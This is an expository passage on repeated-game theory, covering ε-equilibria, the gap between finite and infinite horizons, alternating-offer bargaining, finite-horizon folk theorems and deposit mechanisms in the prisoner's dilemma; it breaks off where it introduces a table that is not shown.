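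In an endless game, the ex ante and contemporaneous versions can disagree however small ε is. Mailath and colleagues describe two players who each take or pass in every period, and the first take ends the game. A player who takes alone in period t gets δ^(−t)/2, and the other gets nothing. If both take, each gets (δ^(−t) − 1)/2. The prize grows as fast as the players discount it, so a lone take is worth 1/2 at the start whenever it comes. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, an agreement that both take in period 38 passes the ex ante test, because pre-empting the other player adds less than 0.01 to a payoff of about 0.49. But pre-empting in period 37 gains 0.45 when measured in that period's payoffs. Players who apply the contemporaneous test would therefore take one period earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until somebody takes in period 0.

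Whether the objection succeeds depends on why players would accept less than the best payoff. If Row works out the payoffs of every strategy but accepts one within 0.01 of the best, Row should also notice that Column could gain a whole unit in the last round. Row must either fail to look ahead or believe that Column cannot change strategy later. Mailath and colleagues find the first assumption odd in a player who calculates so well. If strategies are irrevocable, there is little reason to ask what players would want to do after each history, and a plain ε-equilibrium would be enough.

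Contemporaneous ε-equilibrium has a similar problem, as they admit, because a player who can check that a strategy is within ε of the best could simply choose the best. They consider the possibility that players do not calculate at all, and that selection or imitation favours strategies with higher payoffs but is too noisy to remove small differences. Such a process would act on payoffs from the whole game, which supports Radner's ex ante measure. In the 91-round dilemma, players who defect only in the last round would earn 0.025% more than the rest and might take a very long time to spread. But once they had spread, players who defected one round earlier would have about the same advantage. Noisy selection may therefore slow the unravelling without preventing it.

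Radner also defined a version in which players judge a deviation when they come to it, by its effect on their average payoff over the remaining rounds. Suppose the dilemma lasts 1,000 undiscounted rounds, ε is 0.01, and both players use the trigger strategy up to round 901 and defect in the last 99. The best deviation is to defect in round 901, when 100 rounds remain. It gains 1 in total, or 0.01 per remaining round, which does not exceed ε, so the players forgo it. Cooperation could also end earlier, but not later. In a game of a million rounds, the players would still need to defect only in the last 99. Benoît and Krishna consider models of this kind closer to observed behaviour than the endless game.

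### A small average loss and a small total loss

A small average loss per round can add up to a large total. With an ε of 0.01 per round, a player in a game of 10,000 undiscounted rounds may pass up 100 units. One ε-equilibrium then has Row defecting throughout while Column cooperates in 100 rounds and gets nothing in return. Benoît and Krishna therefore also use a standard that they trace to Chien-fu Chou and John Geanakoplos. In an Ω-satisficing equilibrium, no player can gain more than Ω over the whole game by changing strategy. The trigger strategies meet this standard at every length if Ω is at least 1, because a player who follows them in the dilemma forgoes only one unit in total. Without discounting, the standard is the same as the contemporaneous test of Mailath and colleagues, and any Ω below 1 rules out cooperation by players who do not randomize.

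Benoît and Krishna point out that the total standard also has a weakness. One unit is little compared with the 2,000 that a player earns over 1,000 rounds of cooperation, but it is a third of the 3 units still available in the last round. They prove a result that meets both standards. For each stage game there is a fixed Ω, which does not depend on the length of the game, such that ε-equilibria with a total loss of no more than Ω can approximate every payoff the folk theorem allows as the game grows long and the players become patient. This remains true as the permitted average loss shrinks to zero.

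Chou and Geanakoplos (1985), in *On Finitely Repeated Games and Pseudo-Nash Equilibria*, confine the departure from optimal play to the last round, where they allow any play, and require every earlier move to be exactly optimal. In the running dilemma, suppose that in the last round both players cooperate if nobody has defected before and defect otherwise. One round earlier, a player who defects gains 1 and loses 2δ. Cooperation is then exactly optimal in every round but the last if δ is at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the endless game. Geanakoplos and Chou (1988) later presented the idea as a study of promises in *The Power of Commitment*, aiming to show how much the ability to make commitments can achieve.

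The commitment has to be worth a full unit when there are only two moves, but any positive amount is enough when there is a continuous range of moves. In the effort game, an effort of a gives the other player a and reduces the player's own payoff by a²/2. Without discounting, a player who will accept a total loss of Ω is willing to make a last-round effort of √(2Ω), even though making no effort would give that player a higher payoff. If Ω is 0.0001, this effort is only about 0.014, but the threat of withholding it can support a larger effort in the round before, and so on.

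| Round | Sustainable effort, if Ω = 0.0001 | Sustainable effort, if Ω = 0.00000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| Second-last | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Third-last | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Fourth-last | 1 | 0.61 |
| Fifth-last and all earlier rounds | 1 | 1 |

The efficient effort is 1. A commitment worth 0.0001 units thus sustains full cooperation in all but the last three rounds, and one worth 0.00000001 units sustains it in all but the last four. Chou and Geanakoplos proved more generally that if a game with continuous moves has an inefficient one-shot equilibrium, any positive Ω yields the whole folk theorem in long games between patient players. Benoît and Krishna restate this result.

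Continuous moves also weaken the objection that the loss is large compared with what remains. At an Ω of 0.0001, a player in the last round gives up 0.0001 out of a possible 0.014, or about 0.7%, and the proportion falls as Ω shrinks. Players need to depart so little from exact optimization that the infinite-horizon model looks like a fair description of all but the last few rounds. In the two-move dilemma, someone must still give up a whole unit in the last round.

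### Dividing a pie by alternating offers

In some games the number of rounds matters much less. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, two players divide a pie worth 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles and begin the next round, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by δ. The finite version allows at most n offers, and if the responder refuses the last one, neither player gets anything.

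Backward induction solves the finite version. If only one offer is possible, the proposer keeps everything, since the responder can get nothing by refusing. If two are possible, the responder to the first offer would take the whole pie in the next round, which is worth δ now. The first proposer therefore gives the responder δ and keeps 1 − δ. In general, if a proposer with n − 1 offers left keeps xₙ₋₁, a proposer with n offers left must give the responder δxₙ₋₁ and keeps

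xₙ = 1 − δxₙ₋₁ = (1 − (−δ)^n)/(1 + δ).

As n grows, this share tends to 1/(1 + δ), the first proposer's share in the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game.

| Possible offers | First proposer's share, δ = 0.9 | First proposer's share, δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.048 |
| 11 | 0.691 | 0.952 |
| 50 | 0.524 | 0.198 |
| 51 | 0.529 | 0.803 |
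| No limit | 0.526 | 0.503 |

The finite shares alternate above and below the limit because the first proposer makes the last offer when the number of offers is odd, and the opponent makes it when the number is even. The distance from the limit is δ^n/(1 + δ), which falls below one percentage point at 38 offers when δ = 0.9 and at 390 when δ = 0.99. The endless model is therefore a poor guide to a short negotiation between patient people. With ten possible offers and δ = 0.99, the first proposer gets less than 5% of the pie, but the endless model predicts an almost equal split.

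The same calculation shows why the endless game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose the players have refused fifty offers. The next proposer's share of the pie is known only to lie between 0 and 1. In round 50 the responder accepts anything worth more than waiting and refuses anything worth less, so the round-50 proposer's share lies between 1 − δ and 1, an interval of width δ. Each further step back multiplies the width by δ, so by round 1 it is δ^50. With δ = 0.9, the first proposer's share must lie between 0.524 and 0.529 in every subgame perfect equilibrium. The endpoints are the first proposer's shares in the games with 50 and 51 offers. Starting from a later round makes the interval as narrow as one likes, so the first proposer's share must be 1/(1 + δ).

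The range of possible payoffs in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma does not narrow in this way. At δ = 0.9, the rounds after the fiftieth can be worth 20 to each player if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, valued at the start of round 51. Discounting reduces this difference to 18 in round 50, but the prospect of later cooperation also makes cooperation possible in round 50, which adds 2. The difference is therefore 20 again, and the same holds in every earlier round. In bargaining, there is only one pie to divide, so the prospect of a later agreement adds nothing to offset the discounting.

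### Continuity at infinity

Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, first published in 1983, give a theorem that covers both games and requires payoffs to be continuous at infinity. Carmona (2003) states this condition in *On Games of Perfect Information*: for every positive amount, there is a round T such that any two courses of play that are the same through round T give each player payoffs that differ by less than that amount. Discounting ensures this whenever the payoffs per round are bounded. Long-run average payoffs do not meet the condition, since the first million rounds do not affect them.

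Under this condition, a strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game if and only if it is the limit of a sequence of perfect ε-equilibria of games that stop after T rounds, as T goes to infinity and ε goes to zero. Here ε is defined ex ante, and strategies converge if the actions they prescribe after each history converge.

Cutting the game off after round T has little effect on payoffs valued from the start of the game. Let w be the most that play after round T can change any player's payoff. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) shows how much ε grows when an equilibrium of one game is used in the other. An ε-equilibrium of the shortened game is an (ε + w)-equilibrium of the infinite one, because a player who deviates may also gain up to w after round T. An ε-equilibrium of the infinite game is an (ε + 2w)-equilibrium of the shortened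 one, because the cut may lower the payoff from following the strategy by up to w and raise the payoff from the best deviation by up to w.

These bounds cover the worst case. In the running dilemma with δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, payoffs per round range from −1 to 3. With payoffs measured as discounted averages, w is therefore 4 × 0.9^50, or about 0.021, and an exact equilibrium of the infinite game is guaranteed to be a 0.041-equilibrium of the finite game. Under the trigger strategies, a player can gain at most 0.1 × 0.9^49, or about 0.0006, by deviating, which is roughly one-seventieth of that bound.

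In the prisoner's dilemma, the finite game has many ε-equilibria when T is large, including steady cooperation and permanent defection, and the infinite game correspondingly has many exact equilibria. In the bargaining game, the ε-equilibria are close together. A small tolerance at the start allows large mistakes in later rounds, but discounted to round 1, each mistake is still worth at most about ε, and rounds in the distant future have almost no weight. With δ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and a very large number of possible offers, players who do not randomize cannot move the first proposer's share more than about 0.03 from 0.526. This range shrinks to a single point as ε falls. One can therefore use the theorem to learn how many equilibria an infinite game has by studying the ε-equilibria of finite games, and not only their exact equilibria.

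A decision problem with one player shows why continuity at infinity matters. The player receives 1 − 1/t for stopping in round t and 0 for never stopping. With T rounds, the best plan is to stop in round T. As T grows, these plans converge to never stopping, which gives the lowest possible payoff. The infinite problem has no best plan, because stopping one round later always gives a higher payoff. Continuity at infinity fails here because play after round T can change the payoff by nearly 1, however large T is, so exact solutions of the finite problems do not lead to a solution of the infinite one.

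#### Why the endless equilibria are not finite ones

An equilibrium of the endless game need not be an exact equilibrium of a long finite game. The trigger strategies, for example, are not an exact equilibrium of the dilemma at any finite length, and they appear in the limit only because ε is positive at every step. A limit of exact equilibria of the finite games, however, must be an equilibrium of the endless game, because exact equilibria are ε-equilibria for every ε. Permanent defection is one such limit. Someone who studies only exact equilibria of finite games will therefore make no false claim about the endless dilemma, but will miss all the cooperative equilibria.

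Mailath and colleagues note that the length of the game must also grow quickly enough as ε shrinks, or only defection remains. With δ = 0.95 and N = 90, the trigger strategies pass at an ε of 0.0099 and fail at 0.0098. If ε were always half of 0.95^N, it would tend to zero as N grew, but players who do not randomize would defect throughout at every length. More generally, Mailath and colleagues prove that in any given finite game with finitely many moves, once ε is small enough, the ex ante and contemporaneous tests both select exactly the subgame perfect equilibria among strategies without randomization.

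Fudenberg and Levine's theorem has no counterpart for the contemporaneous test. For small ε, players who meet that test in the finite dilemma defect however long the game is, so no sequence of their equilibria converges to the trigger strategies. Someone who accepts the objection to Radner's measure therefore cannot use the theorem to justify cooperation in a long finite game. The theorem is still useful for finding the equilibria of infinite-horizon games by way of finite ones.

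Carmona uses finite approximations in this way for games in which only one player moves at a time. He replaces the payoffs with simplified ones that depend only on the first k rounds and take finitely many values, then solves the simplified game by backward induction. For a large enough k, the solution is a perfect ε-equilibrium of the original game. He applies this to a race in which two players take turns spending money to progress towards a prize. The payoffs jump when a player reaches the prize, so a standard existence theorem does not apply, but discounting makes the payoffs continuous at infinity. Carmona lets ε shrink to zero to show that the race has an exact subgame perfect equilibrium. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) extends the approach to other simplifications. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the equilibria of a game to be limits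 of ε-equilibria in games with fewer strategies.

Another approach shortens the players' memory but leaves the game endless. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) shows that players can follow an exact Nash equilibrium for a fixed number of steps and then switch to strategies that ignore further history, without any player being able to gain more than ε by deviating. The number of steps required grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy, but exponentially with the size of the game. In a large game, the switch may therefore come too late to be useful in practice.

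### When both horizons give the same answer

Bargaining shares approach their infinite-horizon values but never equal them. By contrast, *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* describes a game that has exactly the same subgame perfect equilibrium at every finite horizon and at the infinite one. Two players share a resource, and in round t each either uses it sustainably or liquidates it. If both use it sustainably, each receives rₜ and the game continues. Any liquidation ends the game, so nobody can punish it afterwards. If only one player liquidates, that player gets 5gₜ and the other gets gₜ. If both liquidate, each gets 2gₜ.

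Three conditions together make immediate liquidation the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

- In every round, 5gₜ exceeds rₜ + 2δgₜ₊₁. If both players are going to liquidate in the next round, it then pays to do so alone in this one.
- From some round on, the discounted liquidation value δgₜ₊₁ is at most a fixed fraction q of gₜ, with q below 1.
- The discounted value of all future sustainable use becomes negligible compared with gₜ.

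In a finite game, the first condition is enough if liquidating alone also beats sustainable use in the last round. In a game with no last round, the other two conditions provide a substitute. They guarantee that in some distant round the present prize is worth more than anything a player could gain by waiting, however favourably the opponent plays. Backward induction can then start from that round.

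The paper gives the example gₜ = e^√t and rₜ = t, which satisfies all three conditions at every discount factor below 1. With δ = 0.9, a player in round 70 can get about 21,500 by liquidating alone. Waiting can bring at most 790 from sustainable use plus 95.5% of the present prize, or about 21,300. A player who expects the other to continue would therefore not wait beyond round 70, and the first condition then implies that both players liquidate in round 1. Each player gets 2e, or about 5.4, in a game of any finite length and also in the infinite game. If neither ever liquidated, each would get 100.

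The third condition fails when the finite and infinite horizons give different results. Let gₜ and rₜ both equal 1 in every round. The first two conditions hold, so players with a known last round liquidate at once and get 2 each. In the endless game, sustainable use is worth 1/(1 − δ) and liquidating alone is worth 5, so preserving the resource forever is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.8. At δ = 0.9 it gives each player 10. Payoffs in this version are continuous at infinity, as in the repeated dilemma, but the value of continued cooperation never becomes small compared with the temptation to end it.

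## A game with two one-shot equilibria

Cooperation unravels in the finite prisoner's dilemma because both players defect in the last round whatever has happened before. If the stage game has a second equilibrium, players who optimize exactly can base their last-round actions on earlier play.

Add a third action, P, to the running example. If both players choose P, each gets −2. If exactly one does, both get −3.

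| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −3, −3 |
| Row defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
| Row plays P | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets −1 by cooperating or −3 by playing P, instead of 0. Mutual P is also an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets −3 instead of −2. Mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium.

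### A last round that depends on earlier conduct

Suppose both players cooperate through round T − 1 and defect in round T, but switch to P for the rest of the game if anyone departs from this plan. Neither player can gain by departing in the last round, because mutual defection and mutual P are both one-shot equilibria. A player who defects in round T − 1 gains 1 immediately but gets −2 instead of 0 in round T, a discounted loss of 2δ. Cooperation therefore holds if δ is at least 1/2. A player who defects earlier would lose more, so the same condition is enough.

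In a game of twenty undiscounted rounds, each player gets 2 nineteen times and 0 once, an average of 1.9. Without P the average would be 0. With T rounds, the average is 2/T below the 2 per round that each player gets in the infinitely repeated game, a gap of 0.01 when T is 200. No equilibrium gives the pair a higher total, since their combined payoff is at most 0 in the last round and at most 4 in any other.

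These strategies depend on the length of the game, so the players must agree on it. If Row believes that round 20 is the last and Column believes that round 21 is, Column will see Row's planned defection in round 20 as a breach and respond with P.

The same threat can make a player accept a lower payoff than permanent defection would give. Suppose Row defects and Column cooperates in the first nineteen of twenty undiscounted rounds, both defect in the last, and any deviation triggers P for the rest of the game. Row then averages 2.85 and Column −0.95. Column accepts this because defecting gains 1 once but brings −2 in every later round. With discounting, this also requires δ ≥ 1/2. Without P in the game, Column could always secure 0.

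The threat is credible in the sense of subgame perfection, because a player who expects the other to choose P does best to choose it too. But after a defection in round T − 1, both players would rather play the other equilibrium and get 0. If they can talk before the last round and agree to forget the defection, the threat no longer deters it, and cooperation unravels as before.

This difficulty does not arise when punishing leaves the punisher no worse off. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) gives a two-round example in which Column gets 1 whatever happens, while Row gets 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in another. Row accepts 2 in the first round, although a different move would give 3, because taking the 3 would lead to Row's worse equilibrium in the second round. Column has no reason either to forgive Row or to punish.

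Cooperation in the finite game also depends on payoffs that nobody receives if both players follow the plan. Suppose a player who defects against P got −1.9 instead of −3. Defecting would then be better than P against every move, so mutual defection would be the only one-shot equilibrium and the players could not cooperate in a finite game of any length. In the infinitely repeated game, the threat of permanent defection would still sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/3.

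### Why the finite game needs more patience

The players can use more than one closing round, with mutual defection in all of them if nobody has departed and mutual P otherwise. A defector then loses 2 in each. Two closing rounds lower the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.366, three to 0.343 and four to 0.336. However many there are, the threat stays below

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ),

which exceeds the immediate gain of 1 only if δ is above 1/3.

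Cooperation requires less patience in the endless game. If a player defects there, play switches permanently from cooperation to P, and the defector loses 4 in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/5. For δ from 1/5 up to 1/3, the endless game sustains cooperation, but no game of finite length does if the players do not randomize.

More elaborate strategies don't help. Suppose the players must play one of the two one-shot equilibria in every later round. A player's best and worst discounted payoffs from those rounds then differ by less than 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at most 1 in this range. If the current moves are not a one-shot equilibrium, at least one player can gain 1 or more immediately by deviating, so the players must play a one-shot equilibrium in the current round too. They must play one in the last round, so by backward induction they must play one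 in every round.

In a finite game, only the difference between the two one-shot equilibria can sustain cooperation in the last cooperative round, because no cooperation follows it. The change at the threshold is abrupt. At δ = 0.34, four closing rounds support cooperation in all earlier rounds, however many there are, but at δ = 0.33 the players defect or play P throughout, even if the game lasts a million rounds.

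Randomizing narrows the gap a little. The stage game has a third equilibrium, in which each player defects with probability 1/4 and plays P with probability 3/4, for an expected payoff of −2.25. With this equilibrium as the threat, the closing rounds can support cooperation when δ is above 4/13 (about 0.31), while the threshold for the infinitely repeated game falls to about 0.19.

When the two equilibria have similar payoffs, cooperation may require a long game even without discounting. If mutual P paid −0.1 instead of −2, it would take ten closing rounds to offset a gain of 1, so players who do not randomize could cooperate in an eleven-round game but not a ten-round one. Yang and Rinard show that the shortest game in which players depart from one-shot equilibrium play can be arbitrarily long, so solving one length after another never rules out such behaviour. For two-player games, they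 instead give a necessary and sufficient condition on the stage game for such behaviour, and an algorithm that checks it.

### Folk theorems for finite games

The construction extends to many other games. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem for games with a known last round. It requires that each player have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game and that the set of feasible payoffs have as many dimensions as there are players. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for infinitely repeated games has the same dimension condition. If the finite game is long enough, the average payoffs in its subgame perfect equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any that the infinite-horizon folk theorem covers. The original theorem has no discounting, but later versions allow it.

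In the example, the worst punishment is itself an equilibrium, so the players need no further reason to carry it out. In other games, holding a player to the minmax payoff can lower the punishers' own payoffs, so the strategies have to reward them for punishing. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, sets out such strategies in five phases.

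- On the main path, the players make the moves that give the intended payoffs.
- Near the end, they switch to a fixed sequence of closing rounds with favourable equilibria.
- If someone departs early, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for a set number of rounds.
- They then play for a further set number of rounds in a way that leaves the offender worse off than under the original plan and is better for those who punished. Afterwards they return to the main path. A player who refuses to punish becomes the next target.
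- If someone departs too late for all this, the players replace the favourable closing rounds with ones that are bad for the offender.

The number of closing rounds depends on how much a player could gain during the punishments, but not on the length of the game. The effect of the closing rounds on the average payoff therefore vanishes as the game grows longer.

Smith also shows that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs in the one-shot game. In his three-player example, players 1 and 2 get 2 in every one-shot equilibrium, but player 3 can get 2 or 3. Player 3 also has a move, R, that is always worse for player 3 than the alternative. In the relevant case, R lowers player 3's payoff by 4, so without discounting, the threat of losing 1 in each of four closing rounds is enough to make player 3 choose it. When player 3 plays R, the only equilibrium between the other two gives player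 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Player 2 can therefore also be rewarded or punished in a five-round game. Players 2 and 3 can then be induced to make moves that hold player 1 to 0, and in games of nineteen or more rounds, player 1 also has more than one equilibrium payoff.

Smith says that a game has recursively distinct equilibrium payoffs if this procedure eventually reaches everyone. This condition is necessary and sufficient for the version of the finite folk theorem that adjusts the minmax payoff for players who share the same interests. If the procedure stops before reaching everyone, each player it has not reached gets exactly their one-shot equilibrium payoff in every subgame perfect equilibrium, at every finite length and every δ. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the procedure reaches no one.

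The extension matters less in practice than in theory. Smith points out that almost any small change to the payoffs of a game that meets his condition but not Benoît and Krishna's would give every player two equilibrium payoffs from the start.

Smith's theorem is correct, but Ghislain-Herman Demeze-Jouatsa's *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"* (2018) shows that his five-phase strategies can fail if two players have the same interests. When the others punish one of these players, Smith's strategies prescribe no response to deviations by either of the two, and at least one may gain by deviating. Demeze-Jouatsa's proof uses a larger set of closing sequences, which can reward or punish players with different interests almost independently of one another.

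#### When only some players can be disciplined

Suppose one pair of players plays the game with P while another pair plays the plain dilemma, and neither pair affects the other's payoffs. Together they form a four-player game that fails Smith's condition, because nothing can deter the second pair from defecting. The first pair can still cooperate exactly as before. Smith's result determines the second pair's payoffs but not the payoffs available to the first.

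*A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2020) fills this gap for subgame perfect equilibria without randomization. The theorem describes every payoff that such equilibria can approach as the game grows longer, whether or not the usual folk theorem holds. It covers any stage game with compact sets of moves, including every game with finitely many moves (Demeze-Jouatsa, *Essays on finitely repeated games*, 2019). It replaces the usual requirements that payoffs be feasible and exceed each player's minimum with recursive feasibility and recursive effective individual rationality. In the four-player example, equilibria can approach average payoffs of 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second, but not 2 for everyone.

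### Any ending with a large enough threat

In their 1998 synthesis, Benoît and Krishna study T rounds of a stage game followed by an arbitrary end-game, which need not consist of more rounds of the same stage game. The end-game has a threat of M if it has one equilibrium to play when nobody has deviated and, for each player, another equilibrium in which that player gets at least M less. A single closing round with P thus has a threat of 2.

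They prove that, for each stage game, a threat of some fixed size M is enough. If the end-game has a threat of at least M whenever δ is close to 1, the set of average payoffs in subgame perfect equilibria approaches the full set that the folk theorem allows as T goes to infinity and then δ goes to 1. The required M does not grow with the number of rounds.

The end-game can be effective even though a fixed loss at the end is negligible compared with the payoffs from thousands of earlier rounds, because it only has to deter deviations in the last stretch, where too little time is left for punishments within the repeated game. Players can then use the loss of cooperation in that stretch as a larger threat in the rounds before it. In the plain dilemma, an ending with a threat slightly above 1 can support ten rounds of cooperation when δ is close to 1. Defecting in all ten rounds is also an equilibrium,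 and it gives each player about 20 less. The ten rounds and the ending therefore form a new end-game with a threat of about 20, which can support more demanding plans in earlier rounds.

When the stage game has an inefficient equilibrium, Benoît and Krishna show that the first threat must exceed the gain from deviating once from some outcome that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. In the plain dilemma, this gain is 1 for players who do not randomize, so a threat slightly above 1 supports the whole range of folk-theorem payoffs, including cooperation. With a continuous range of moves, as in the effort game, any positive threat is enough.

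The theorem covers results that look very different. Players who accept small losses can follow different closing sequences, as in Radner's cartel. A monetary stake or doubt about another player's motives can also create the threat. An infinitely repeated game fits too, because it can be treated as T rounds followed by another infinitely repeated game. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the threat is then the loss of all later cooperation.

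Players may also retire at different times. Suppose each plays for a fixed number of rounds, and a newcomer replaces whoever leaves while the other player stays. An older player who has behaved well can defect shortly before leaving while the younger one cooperates. The younger player accepts this because many rounds remain. The older player would lose this reward by defecting earlier, so cooperation is possible in the plain dilemma even though everyone knows their own last round. Benoît and Krishna derive a folk theorem for such overlapping generations, provided that lives and overlaps are long enough.

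They also consider a relationship of fixed length in which the players move more and more often. If the payoffs in the table are for a whole year and the players choose once a week, a single defection gains only about 1/52 of a unit, so an ending in which each player can lose 0.02 units is enough to support cooperation. Cooperation depends on how often the players can respond before the end, and a year can contain many or few such opportunities.

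### The order of the two limits

A folk theorem for finitely repeated games with discounting involves two limits, one as T goes to infinity and one as δ goes to 1. The order of the limits does not matter if the end-game's total payoffs stay bounded as δ approaches 1. They stay bounded when the end-game has a fixed number of rounds, and its share of the average payoff then goes to zero as the earlier part of the game gets longer.

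Suppose instead that the end-game is endless. The players play T rounds of the plain dilemma, and then a single equilibrium choice determines whether they each receive 1 or 0 in every later round. When δ is close to 1, the threat of receiving 0 is large enough to sustain cooperation throughout the first T rounds. With T = 100 and δ = 0.9, the ending has a weight of less than 0.003% in the average discounted payoff, which is almost exactly 2. With the same T and δ = 0.9999, the ending has a weight of about 99%, and the average is about 1.01. The players can therefore average close to 2 if T goes to infinity first, but no more than 1 if δ goes to 1 first, because the ending then has all the weight in the average.

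The order also matters when comparing finite games with the endless game. In the enlarged dilemma at δ = 0.3, players who do not randomize average at most 0 at every finite length, so the same bound holds in the limit as T grows. The endless game at the same δ allows 2. Letting δ approach 1 removes the gap. Benoît and Krishna confirm David Pearce's conjecture that, with recursively distinct payoffs, long undiscounted games have the same limit as endless games with ever more patient players, but they note that the two can differ at any fixed δ. The theorem therefore justifies replacing a long game between very patient players with an endless one, but not at an arbitrary estimated discount factor.

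### When players cannot see each other's moves

All these results assume that the players see every move. In many relationships they see only a noisy public signal, such as a market price that depends on secret outputs. *A folk theorem for finitely repeated games with public monitoring* (Hörner and Renault, 2023) shows that any average equilibrium payoff of a finitely repeated game of this kind is also an equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game if the players are sufficiently patient. The paper considers equilibria in which players respond only to the public signals. The converse requires further conditions.

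Consider a three-player game with two one-shot equilibria, whose payoffs are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each player's payoff differs between the two equilibria, so the folk theorem holds in long finitely repeated games where players observe each other's moves. It also holds in the infinitely repeated game where players observe only a noisy signal. It fails in finitely repeated games with the noisy signal, where equilibrium payoffs stay on the line between the two one-shot payoff vectors, however long the game is.

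The reason is that the players cannot reliably tell from the signal who deviated. At the problematic combination of moves, a deviation by player 1 produces signal u, one by player 2 produces signal v, and one by player 3 produces either with equal probability. Later play must punish player 1 after u and must not reward player 2 after v. But on the line between the two equilibria, players 1 and 2 can lose only if player 3 gains, so punishing them gives player 3 a reason to deviate.

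Hörner and Renault restore the folk theorem under three conditions. The one-shot equilibrium payoffs must span as many dimensions as there are players, the signals must allow the players to distinguish one player's departures from another's, and no player can gain by secretly failing to carry out a punishment. For each condition, they give a game that meets the other two but in which the folk theorem fails. Their proof also uses a public random signal for coordination, and they leave open whether it is necessary.

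The enlarged dilemma does not meet the first condition. Its three one-shot equilibria give payoffs of (0, 0), (−2, −2) and (−2.25, −2.25), which lie on one line, so the closing rounds always reward or punish both players together. Hörner and Renault allow a weaker version of the condition, in which the equilibrium payoffs of some finite repetition of the game span the required dimensions.

Some signals rule out cooperation. *Finitely repeated games with semi-standard monitoring* (Contou-Carrère and Tomala, 2010) studies a model in which players see only which group each action belongs to. In an equilibrium without randomization, no player then chooses an action if another in the same group gives them a higher payoff in that round. Suppose that the players of the enlarged dilemma can see whether someone has chosen P but cannot distinguish cooperation from defection, and learn their payoffs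 only after the last round. Players can still threaten to choose P, but they cannot tell when a partner has defected. They therefore cannot sustain mutual cooperation, however many rounds they play.

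## A prisoner's dilemma with a stake paid out at the end

The plain prisoner's dilemma has no second one-shot equilibrium to use as a threat in the last round, but players can create a threat by putting money at risk. Salizzoni and colleagues let each player build up a stake during the game and recover it at the end, unless that player was the first to break the agreement.

Each round has three steps.

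1. Both players choose their moves simultaneously.
2. They see both moves and receive the payoffs of the round.
3. Each decides whether to pay that round's deposit to a neutral intermediary, and both see who has paid.

Deposits are voluntary and earn no interest. If both players keep to the plan through round T, each gets back an agreed refund, which cannot exceed that player's own deposits. The first player to depart from the plan, by making the wrong move or withholding a deposit, gets nothing back. The other player still recovers their own deposits, up to the agreed refund. After a departure, both players defect and stop making deposits.

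### Why small deposits are enough

The plan comes from the endless game. It can be any sequence of moves that satisfies the following condition with some positive margin m. In every round, continuing must be worth at least m more to each player than the most tempting departure followed by that player's worst one-shot equilibrium for ever. In the running dilemma, steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 3, so the margin is

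m = 2/(1 − δ) − 3,

which is 17 when δ is 0.9.

Ending the game after round T removes the later payoffs, which were part of the reason to cooperate. Far from the end, the missing payoffs use up less than half of the margin. The proof keeps the deposits small enough to use up at most the other half, so players cooperate in these rounds even without a refund. The missing payoffs use up half or more of the margin only in the closing rounds, and the number of these rounds does not grow with T. For those rounds, the proof makes the refund larger than anything a player could gain by departing.

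The players must also be able to build up such a refund. Suppose each deposits d in every round. From the standpoint of any round, all the deposits still to come cost at most

d + δd + δ²d + … = d/(1 − δ),

however long the game lasts. The stake, on the other hand, grows by d every round. With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the deposits never cost more than 0.1 in present value, but a hundred of them add up to a stake of 1. In round 1, a refund of 1 a hundred rounds later is worth almost nothing, and nobody would pay for the sake of the refund alone. Players pay in the early rounds because withholding a deposit would end cooperation immediately. In the last round, when no later cooperation remains to lose, the refund is worth its full amount.

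### How many rounds the players need

In the running dilemma with δ = 0.9, only the last round needs a refund. If both players will cooperate in round T, cooperating in round T − 1 is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, more than the 3 from defecting. In round T, defecting gains a player 1, so the stake must be at least 1. Salizzoni and colleagues show that in any prisoner's dilemma the smallest possible stake equals the gain from defecting once in the last round, whatever δ and T are.

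Two rounds are therefore enough. Each player cooperates in round 1, deposits 1, cooperates in round 2 and gets the deposit back. A player who defects in round 2 gains 1 but loses the deposit, and a slightly larger deposit would break the tie. In round 1, the plan is worth 2 − 1 + 0.9 × (2 + 1) = 3.7, which is more than 3. Each player loses only 0.1 by waiting one round for the refund.

Less patient players need more rounds to build up the stake. Suppose that the plan is worth exactly 3 at the start of every round, just enough to prevent defection. A player who cooperates and deposits d then gets 2 − d + 3δ in total, so the largest acceptable deposit is 3δ − 1. The deposits before the last round must add up to at least 1, which requires

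(T − 1)(3δ − 1) ≥ 1.

No other schedule of deposits works in a shorter game. The table uses the running payoffs to compare this shortest horizon with the horizon for which the proof guarantees cooperation.

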